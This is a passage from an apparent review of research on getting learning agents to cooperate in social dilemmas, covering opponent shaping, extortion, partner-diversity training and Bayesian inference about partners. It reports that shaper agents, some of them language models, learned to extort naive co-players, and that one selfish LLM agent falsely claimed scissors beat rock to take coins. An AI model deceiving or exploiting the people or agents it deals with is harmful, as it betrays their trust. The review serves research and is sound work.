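| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the co-player always cooperates, the extortioner averages 3.73 and the co-player 1.91, and if the co-player always defects, both average 1. The co-player can therefore only raise its own payoff by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and a selfish learner that treats the extortioner as a fixed part of the environment will do so.

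Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS discovered such a strategy by itself against a co-player that always played the best response to its next policy. COALA-PG agents also learned to extort naive learners, and in an exact version of the game they did so even when they started out always defecting.

### When two extortioners meet

If both players use the strategy with χ = 3, each one's gain above mutual defection must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so each player gets 1. But each player can still do better by cooperating more, because the other's strategy rewards it. As both learn, they cooperate more and demand less. Meulemans and colleagues found that agents that had learned to extort naive learners began to cooperate when they trained against each other.

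Naive learners are still important in this process. When Meulemans and colleagues trained shapers against a mixture of naive learners and other shapers, the shapers learned to cooperate with each other. They moved away from defection because playing against naive learners taught them that they could influence a co-player, and playing against each other moved them away from extortion. Groups made up only of shapers could not escape mutual defection, because their members never met a co-player that learned in response to their actions.

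This also helps to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from the co-player's current policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined co-player still behaves much like a real LOLA agent, so the gradient combines the influence of a naive learner with that of another LOLA agent. When Meulemans and colleagues extended the look-ahead to 20 steps, two LOLA agents failed to cooperate. Each was trying to extort the other rather than defecting unconditionally, since the same policy successfully extorted a new naive learner.

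M-FOS needs a similar mixture. Lu and colleagues first trained M-FOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. The final policies were close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gives −1. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners and to reciprocate when playing against itself. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), mutual extortion can lead to cooperation even without naive learners, if the agents adapt to each other within an episode.

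The same pattern appeared in a two-player version of Clean Up. COALA-PG agents got naive co-players to do most of the cleaning and to attack less often. When COALA-PG agents trained with a mixture of naive learners and each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

### Language models that learn in dilemmas

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models need shaping, given that they have already learned a good deal about cooperation from human text. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not simply recall the game. Training used GRPO, a form of policy gradient that compares each result with the average of similar runs. With individual rewards, every model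 became greedy in every game, even though all started out partly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a game called Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5 per player. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the average is 50. Models trained by plain GRPO reported their hands honestly but then asked for every coin.

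Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment to a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and trained it eight times on each game. In each run, the model played against itself and earlier versions of itself. The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split and in a similar game, Split No-Comm, where the players can't talk but know each other's values. The first number is the payoff to the first agent named.

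| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 / 82.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 / 109.8 | 41.6 / 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy co-players. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, as a selfish agent would. Without the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run.

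The researchers also trained new selfish agents against fixed co-players. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the new agent learned to take most of the coins. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model went along with it. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because that earned it the most.

The method isn't yet reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to every agent's rewards, although the trained agent sees only its own observations. All the games had two players.

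*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea behind M-FOS to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. In each trial, a shaper and a naive learner played five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode, and the shaper only after the whole trial. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome. After training, each pair played 100 more games.

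| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated less, but enough to keep its co-player cooperating, and finally defected almost all the time. Giving an agent the extra information without training it as a shaper did not produce this result. In Stag Hunt, the shaper led both agents to their best outcome.

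Garcia Segura and colleagues achieved mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only by changing the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its co-player defected. Mutual cooperation in this experiment therefore depended on a social preference as well as shaping.

### Shaping as exploitation

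These results support the objection that shaping is mainly a way to exploit other learners. Foerster and colleagues themselves call LOLA "a way to exploit a naive learner", and Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that their techniques could let one agent manipulate others for its own gain.

Press and Dyson's extortion leaves the co-player at least as well off as mutual defection would, since the co-player can always refuse to cooperate. But a shaper can do more harm to a co-player that adapts slowly. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and its co-player −2.14, which is worse than the −2 of mutual defection. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection, and the naive learner never caught up. The co-player in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment also did much worse than the 1.00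 it would have got from mutual defection.

Defenders of shaping can reply that naive learners are the problem, and that shapers cooperate once everyone has the same ability. An owner whose agent is being exploited has good reason to upgrade it. But the abilities may not stay equal. Foerster and colleagues found no gain from exploiting LOLA with a version that looked one level deeper, yet Lu and colleagues later reported that M-FOS scored −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09. They had trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. When they used PPO instead, both agents averaged close to −1, so finding the exploit seems to depend on the optimiser. Two equally able shapers may also want different splits of the gains, and the crashes in Chicken show how much both can lose in a standoff.

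Research on evolution gives some reason for optimism. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reports that extortionate strategies do not take over evolving populations. This would make sense if two extortioners earn no more from each other than two defectors do. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. These findings are less reassuring for an agent whose only partner is an extortioner.

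People give in to extortion too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which volunteers played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and the volunteers knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy. More than half of the extortionate strategies averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

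Reciprocity protected best against exploitation in these experiments. A selfish learner could not exploit the fixed Advantage Alignment agent, and both did well. But Piche and colleagues needed every agent's rewards to train that agent, and owners with conflicting interests may refuse to share them. Keeping rewards secret doesn't protect a naive learner, because M-FOS and COALA-PG learned to exploit co-players whose rewards they couldn't observe.

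## The case for training against many kinds of partner

Another way to get agents to cooperate is to change whom they train with. An agent that always meets the same kind of partner can earn a high return while ignoring what that partner does. If its partners vary and it can't tell in advance which kind it will meet, it earns more by watching them and adjusting.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gives the example of an agent playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a co-player that always defects in half the games and plays tit-for-tat in the other half. The agent will learn to follow the co-player's lead, cooperating with tit-for-tat and defecting against the defector. When two selfish learners train together, both soon defect in every round, so the designer has to supply the variety of partners.

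### Private conventions

Much of the research on varied partners concerns games with a shared reward, where agents can still fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions. A common test is Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a small kitchen and receive the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) found that agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model.

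*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies zero-shot coordination, in which agents train separately, with no agreed strategy, and must cooperate the first time they meet. This problem is narrower than ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may be anybody, because each agent can assume that the other was also built to work with strangers.

In one example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, since its copy always picks the same one. A second agent trained separately does the same, but the chance that it has settled on the same lever is only one in nine, so the pair's expected reward is 0.11. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that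 both can single out.

Other-Play finds this solution by changing the training objective. Let J(π¹, π²) be the expected return when the two agents use policies π¹ and π². Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²))

over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers. In practice, the algorithm relabels the game at random for each agent in every episode. A preference for the third lever then turns into a preference for any of the nine and earns 0.11, but no relabelling moves the 0.9 lever.

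Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Self-play agents developed codes that other agents couldn't read. One agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Since swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, Other-Play relabels them. The table gives average scores for 12 agents trained with each method. The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

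| Method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-Play requires the designer to tell the algorithm what the symmetries are, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One Hanabi agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which relabelling the colours doesn't prevent. Other-Play also works best if the partner uses it too. Hu and colleagues argue that two Other-Play agents are in the best possible equilibrium between training methods, although *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*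 (2021) calls their proof informal and sets out a rigorous criterion. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners who use them. Other-Play therefore makes an agent easier for similar agents to work with, but doesn't teach it to adapt to a partner with its own habits.

### Partners with different habits and skills

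Fictitious Co-Play aims at that kind of adaptation. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, train an agent in two stages:

1. They train 32 agents separately by self-play, starting each from different random weights. They save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
2. They freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them.

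Partners trained separately develop different conventions, and saved versions of them add different levels of skill. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Varying the skill of the training partners mattered a great deal. In Overcooked, a Fictitious Co-Play agent paired with a model of human play made 10.6 deliveries per episode, but only 4.7 if it had trained without earlier versions of its partners. With an untrained partner, leaving out those versions cut deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' network design as well brought no further gain. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play, and the participants preferred them.

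Such agents can still fail when the environment changes. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Fictitious Co-Play agents failed when the goals were moved. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions could handle new positions but did worse with new partners, so varying the environment alone had not prevented private conventions. Zhang and colleagues varied both partners and environments, and also trained the agent to predict the next state, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. With new partners and new goal positions, this agent did about twice as well as those trained with varied positions alone. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with it than with any of five other agents, even though four of those five had trained in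 the two kitchens used in the study and it had not.

*PopGen* (2026) reports a different kind of rigidity, in which agents don't switch jobs to suit their partner. Self-play agents never put an onion in the pot with any of the four partners tested, and Fictitious Co-Play agents also kept to plating. Partners that differ only in their random starting weights and amount of training may be too alike to teach an agent every job. PopGen's own agent put about five onions in the pot per episode when its partner only plated and served soup, but mostly left the onions alone and turned to the dishes when the partner filled the pot.

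### Partners that don't sabotage the game

A designer can get more varied partners by rewarding them for being different. Adversarial diversity trains a set of agents to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other, in the hope that they will find incompatible strategies. But an agent can also score badly with others by sabotaging the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a small Overcooked kitchen, where agents blocked the plates so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't finish a dish. An agent learns little from training with saboteurs, because it can do nothing to improve the outcome.

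The problem also appears in one of their matrix games, in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

One pair of agents could settle on up with left, and another on down with right. Each pair would score 1, and a mixed pair would score 0. If the first pair's column player switched from left to middle, its score with its own partner would fall by only 0.1, but its score with the other row player would fall from 0 to −1. Adversarial diversity favours this switch, even though middle is worse than left whatever the row player does.

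Lauffer and colleagues therefore require every policy to be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. Middle does not meet this requirement. To enforce it, their method, Rational Policy Gradient, gives each agent a second agent called a manipulator. The agent trains almost entirely with its manipulator and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer what the agent learns, so that the agents end up different from each other. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

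In the small kitchen, agents trained by ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. Agents trained with Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both cases. The score of 1.25 was the result of sabotage, and the kitchen leaves little room for different strategies. In two more complicated kitchens, agents trained with the new method did much better with separately trained partners than self-play agents did.

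Rational Policy Gradient can also search for weaknesses in an existing agent. One self-play agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner the method found. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. Its partner went anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

Training was about three times slower than with ordinary adversarial diversity. The gradients are also noisy, and Lauffer and colleagues can't guarantee that the agents learn policies that satisfy their rule. Outside small matrix games, they produced diverse agents only for tasks with shared goals. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, their rule would allow no variety, because defection is the only best response to any strategy. The rule is less restrictive in the repeated game, where even unconditional cooperation is a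 best response to grim trigger if the players are patient, so a pool of partners could include both cooperators and defectors.

### Random and uncertain social preferences

If agents share a reward, an agent only has to learn how its partner acts. In a social dilemma, it must also decide whether to cooperate at all. Baker's method varies how much the agents care about each other, so that a co-player may be a friend in one episode and a rival in the next. It is called randomised uncertain social preferences (RUSP), and each episode begins with three steps:

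1. The algorithm divides the agents into groups at random. A group may have only one member.
2. Within each group, it draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for how much each agent values each member's reward, including its own. It then scales every agent's weights so that they add up to 1. The weights form a reward-sharing matrix W, and agent i trains on the reward Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ, where rⱼ is agent j's reward in the original game.
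3. It shows each agent a private, noisy copy of the matrix. For every agent and every entry, it separately draws an amount of noise between 0 and a maximum, σ_max. The agent knows how noisy each entry is, but not its true value.

In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a reward of 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Suppose an agent gives its co-player's reward a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. Against a cooperator, defecting is worth 4 − 6w and cooperating is worth 2. Against a defector, defecting is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 6w − 2. In a single round, the agent does better by defecting if w is below 1/3 and by cooperating if w is above 1/3, whatever its co-player does. When two agents are in the same group, w is above 1/3 about three times in four, and when they are in separate groups, w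 is 0. Each agent has only a noisy view of the weights, so its co-player's behaviour is useful evidence of the co-player's weights.

Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each agent values only its own reward and no agent's information is noisy. This was possible because the random matrix can produce this selfish game. In the experiments with social preferences described earlier, agents usually kept the same preferences throughout, so their cooperation depended on still valuing others' rewards. The RUSP agents had no such preferences during the test.

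### Direct and indirect reciprocity

In training, each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round, and the test games lasted ten rounds. Ordinary selfish agents learned to defect throughout. Agents trained with RUSP learned to cooperate with each other, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also reciprocated, defecting more often against a co-player that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

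Baker also varied how evenly the agents in a group shared their rewards. With equal sharing and no noise, reciprocity never emerged. The payoffs suggest that agents who always know whether they are in the same group can learn one fixed response for each case and ignore what the other does. Two agents in the same group have w = 1/2 and do best to cooperate whatever happens, while agents in separate groups have w = 0 and a reason to defect in each round.

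The noise also has to be private. When both agents saw the same noisy matrix, they learned to always defect. They cooperated when their noise was equally strong but they saw different noisy values, though they often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity became much more stable when the agents played some of their training games against earlier versions of themselves.

Indirect reciprocity means treating others according to how they have treated third parties. To test for it, Baker used groups of three in which two agents, chosen at random, played each round while the third watched. In one test, the trained agent watched until the last round and then played a stranger that had either always cooperated or always defected. It defected more often against the stranger that had always defected. Selfish agents and agents trained without noise never learned to do this.

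A harder test checked whether agents could keep track of several reputations. A trained agent played a few rounds with another trained agent, and that partner then played against an agent that always defects. The first agent then played both of them. It cooperated more with its earlier partner than with the defector, by as much as 60% in some runs, but it was far from distinguishing them perfectly. Agents learned to do this only when training included noise and frequent games against past versions of the agents.

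RUSP also helped agents form teams. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. If the choice isn't mutual, the agent that made it loses 2 and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while RUSP agents formed pairs that often lasted the whole episode. In a simulated survival game with enough food for only two of three agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode because the other two cooperated to keep it from the food.

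Baker writes that RUSP is "not a silver bullet". In the survival game, learning took millions of episodes, and agents assigned to fixed teams still did better. RUSP produced high collective returns in Clean Up and Commons Harvest, but the noise made no important difference there, so random preferences were enough. All the experiments used small groups.

### Doubt about a co-player's payoffs

Baker connects the method to a result from *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), in which the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that doubt about a co-player can support cooperation even when the players know which round is the last. In the model, a player may suspect that its co-player uses tit-for-tat or has payoffs that make it prefer cooperation.

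Even a small chance that the co-player will reciprocate can make cooperation worthwhile. In a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player might face a co-player that uses tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. The player could always defect, or it could cooperate until the co-player defects and defect in the last round anyway. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating at first earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, while always defecting earns 14. Against a co-player that always defects, cooperating at first earns 9 and always defecting earns 10. Cooperating at first is therefore better on average if 18p is greater than 1 − p, which requires p to be only about 5%. With 100 rounds, about 0.5% is enough. A selfish co-player also has a reason to behave like tit-for-tat, because this keeps the other player cooperating.

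In the 1982 result, the players are uncertain during the game itself, while Baker's RUSP agents learn under uncertainty and then play a test game in which they are told exactly what everyone values. Baker's games also have no announced last round, so cooperation was already a possible equilibrium, and RUSP helped the agents reach it. Still, Baker notes informally that agents generally did better when told that their information was uncertain, even if it was correct, which fits the idea that doubt itself supports cooperation.

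### Working out the partner during the game

Weis and colleagues get agents to cooperate without changing anyone's rewards. Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. A learning agent plays half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent isn't told which kind of co-player it faces.

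An agent can't do well against all these strategies with one fixed policy. With these payoffs, each cooperative move lowers the agent's own payoff by 1, and each cooperative move by the co-player raises it by 2. If the co-player responds only to the agent's last move, steady cooperation beats steady defection when it raises the co-player's probability of cooperating by more than 0.5. If the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are drawn at random, this happens one time in eight. The agent should defect against most such co-players, but first it has to find out whether the one it faces rewards cooperation.

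Each learner is a network with a memory of the whole episode, so it can adapt during play without changing its weights (in-context learning). Weis and colleagues trained such networks with two algorithms. A2C is an ordinary policy-gradient method for independent learners. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game, uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and makes actions with higher simulated returns more likely. In ten runs with different random seeds, learners trained with either algorithm came to cooperate with each other.

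Weis and colleagues explain this by a chain of three effects, which they tested separately:

1. **Inference.** They trained a PPI agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise how a co-player behaved and to switch to a best response within the episode.
2. **Extortability.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, much as shapers extort naive learners.
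3. **Cooperation.** They then trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within an episode, and the weight updates reinforced this, so both became more cooperative over training.

In the mixed pool, all three effects occur together. The fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable, and because the learners are adaptable, they can pressure each other. Earlier work on learning-aware gradients needed a separate group of naive learners for this purpose. Here, each agent adapts quickly within an episode, as a naive learner would over many episodes, while its weights change slowly in response to how others adapt.

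Two other experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the learners trained only with each other, not with the fixed strategies, so they had little reason to develop a general ability to adapt. In the other, the partners were still varied, but at the start of each episode Weis and colleagues told the learners either a fixed strategy's exact probabilities or that the co-player was a learner. An agent with this information can defect against learners without reducing its return against the fixed strategies. Varied partners alone were therefore not enough to produce cooperation, just as random preferences weren't enough for Baker's agents when sharing was equal and everyone knew the matrix.

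The evidence that two extortioners learn to cooperate when trained against each other is weaker for A2C. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some of the five runs later collapsed into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C agent in the second step had also learned a more irregular way of exploiting its co-player, which may not have been plain extortion.

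The experiments cover only the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs are the same in every episode, so an agent has to work out how its co-player acts but not what the co-player's interests are. The learners that cooperated had also trained together, so the experiments don't show how they would treat learners trained separately.

The researchers also chose the pool of fixed strategies. Five probabilities describe any strategy with a one-round memory, so drawing them at random covers all such strategies, but there is no equally simple way to cover the possible policies in Clean Up. An agent that moved at random there would rarely clean the river or respond to anyone who did. RUSP avoids this problem because the agents' changing preferences create the variety, but the designer needs access to every agent's rewards during training in order to mix them.

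## The case for working out what a partner wants

An agent that has trained with many kinds of partner can respond well to each of them, but anything it has inferred about a partner stays implicit in its network's memory. Some researchers instead build agents that hold explicit beliefs about a partner, revise them as the partner acts, and use them to plan. An agent with a hypothesis about what its partner wants can also predict what the partner will do in situations that neither has met before. A more modest version of this view is that an agent need only test how its partner behaves before trusting it.

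### Teams of strangers

In 2010, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged researchers to build an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, a problem known as ad hoc teamwork (*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*). Their example is a group of passers-by who rush to help an injured cyclist. They all want the same thing, but they don't know who has a phone or who knows first aid, and they may not share a language. Rescue robots sent to an earthquake from different countries would face the same problem.

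Stone and colleagues proposed a test for comparing two such agents. The tester draws a competent team from a pool, removes one member at random, puts each candidate in the empty place in turn, and records the team's score. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better teammate. Nobody may alter the other members, so a candidate has to adapt to them or teach them by example. Suppose two agents take turns pulling one of three levers, and one agent knows that their average rewards are 10, 8 and 5. Its teammate can't reach the best lever and, after some bad luck, has settled on the worst. If the first agent demonstrates the 8 lever instead of pulling the 10, the team gets 2 less on that turn, on average, but 3 more on each of the teammate's later turns if the teammate switches.

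*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind ad hoc teamwork: the agents have not coordinated in advance, the new agent doesn't control its teammates, and all the agents share an objective. A teammate may have goals of its own, like a footballer with a bonus for scoring, but these must not conflict with the team's task. Recent work such as *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) still makes the third assumption. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the problem to language models, which have to adapt to each other in ordinary language without an agreed protocol.

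Du and colleagues find the name "ad hoc teamwork" misleading because some research on unfamiliar partners involves strangers who may not share a goal. In that setting, an agent has to reciprocate with like-minded partners and resist those who try to exploit it.

### Updating beliefs about types

A type is a hypothesis about a co-player that fixes its goals or its way of acting. Learning a model of a partner from scratch can take many observations. If the partner's true type, or a similar one, is already on the agent's list, a few may be enough, as *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out. The agent starts with a probability for each type and applies Bayes' rule:

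P(type | history) ∝ P(type) × P(a₁ | type) × … × P(aₜ | type),

where a₁ to aₜ are the co-player's moves, and each probability may depend on what happened before that move.

Suppose a co-player is either a reciprocator, which cooperates with probability 0.9 as long as the agent does, or a selfish type, which cooperates with probability 0.3. The agent initially considers the two types equally likely. Each time the co-player cooperates, the odds that it is a reciprocator are multiplied by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each time it defects, they are divided by 0.7/0.1 = 7.

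| Co-player's moves so far | Odds of a reciprocator | Belief in a reciprocator | Predicted chance of cooperation next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Cooperate | 3 : 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperate twice | 9 : 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Cooperate twice, defect once | 9 : 7 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Cooperate twice, defect twice | 9 : 49 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

In the Stag Hunt used earlier, cooperating is better when the co-player cooperates with a probability above one half. An agent that considers only the next round would therefore keep cooperating after one defection here, but not after two.

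Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, turned this idea into an algorithm called HBA. It combines Harsanyi's types with planning:

1. The designer supplies a list of types, each a small program that takes the history and returns a probability for each action.
2. After every move, HBA updates its beliefs about which type it faces.
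3. For each action it could take, it looks ahead at the possible courses of the game and weights them by its beliefs and the types' predictions.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected return.

Unlike Harsanyi's players, HBA doesn't need a shared distribution of types. Because the types react to what the agent does, the agent also plans how to influence its co-player. The computation required for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so larger games require approximations.

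At a public science exhibition, 186 visitors played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against CJAL, an algorithm that learns how often an opponent takes each action after its own moves. HBA had five types on its list: an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat, a two-round variant of tit-for-tat, an optimist and a pessimist. In over 28% of HBA's games, both sides cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with CJAL. The two algorithms earned about the same, but the total payoff was significantly higher with HBA because the people who played against it earned more.

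People also changed their behaviour during a game. By HBA's estimate, a visitor went through about 4.5 types in 20 rounds. The standard formula handles such changes poorly because it multiplies the probabilities a type gives to each observed move, so a single zero permanently rules that type out. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore replaced the product with a sum that gives more weight to recent moves. At rock-paper-scissors, where 241 other visitors changed type even more often, HBA won about 54% of the time and a simpler learning algorithm won 44%.

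### When the true type is not on the list

An agent using Bayes' rule can compare only the hypotheses it is given. Suppose the co-player in the example above is neither type and cooperates 60% of the time whatever the agent does. After 100 rounds with 60 cooperative moves, the agent puts the odds that the co-player is selfish at about 150,000 to 1, and more evidence only raises those odds. The agent therefore expects cooperation only 30% of the time and defects in the Stag Hunt, even though cooperating against this co-player is worth 1.8 a round and defecting is worth 1.6.

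*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives a starker case, in which an agent must choose the same action as its partner. The partner alternates left, right, left, right, but the agent's only hypothesis is that it alternates right, left, right, left, so the agent picks the wrong side every time. One remedy is to add a general learning model to the agent's fixed hypotheses. If that model eventually learns the partner's real behaviour, the agent's beliefs will shift towards that model.

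A list that is only roughly right can still be useful. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested HBA in a foraging game where three players collect food on a grid and some items need several players to lift. None of the types on HBA's list exactly matched the real players, who saw less of the grid than the list assumed. Some of them also learned, and some switched type at random. HBA still earned more than twice as much per step as three learning algorithms, and more than three times as much when it used the formula that favours recent moves. HBA completed 83% of the games, while the other algorithms completed 73–75% and human players completed them all.

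Even a complete list of possible partner types may not let an agent identify its partner's type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types that both cooperate for as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the first type has a 10% chance of defecting forever and the second a 50% chance. An agent that always cooperates predicts its partner's actions perfectly but never learns the partner's type. Defecting once as a test could end cooperation permanently and would still leave some doubt. If the partner responded with permanent defection, an agent that had considered the two types equally likely would raise its probability for the second type only to 5/6.

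Albrecht and colleagues ran HBA in 78 two-player games with ten types, always including the true one. HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, but its initial beliefs could affect its payoffs long afterwards because its opening moves had already shaped how the other player adapted. HBA tended to earn more when its initial beliefs favoured types against which it would earn the most. When they favoured types that would do well for themselves, the other player earned more, and the results were better for the pair and fairer. A designer who chooses the initial beliefs therefore also influences how the gains are divided.

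### Inferring goals from behaviour

Listing what a partner could want may be easier than listing every way it could act. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be nearly optimal. With several agents, whether an action is optimal depends on what the others do, so the observer also has to assume something about how the agents respond to each other.

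An observer trying to infer what agents want often assumes that they play a Nash equilibrium. If two players always defect in a one-round game, the payoff for mutual defection, P, must be at least the payoff for cooperating with a defector, S. The observer can't infer T or R, the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for mutual cooperation, because neither player ever faced a cooperator. The players could be in a prisoner's dilemma or in a Stag Hunt where each expects the other to defect. If both cooperate in a one-round game, the observer can conclude that R is at least T. In a repeated game, however, players with a large temptation to defect may cooperate because they fear retaliation. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) relaxes the assumption that each agent responds perfectly, so that better responses are only more likely than worse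 ones, but the observer still has to assume a model of how the agents choose.

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) let an agent use itself as a model of the other agent, which avoids collecting a separate set of demonstrations. The agent's policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other's goal. To update that estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts the estimate to make the network more likely to choose the action the other agent took. In the experiments, it made ten adjustments after each observed move.

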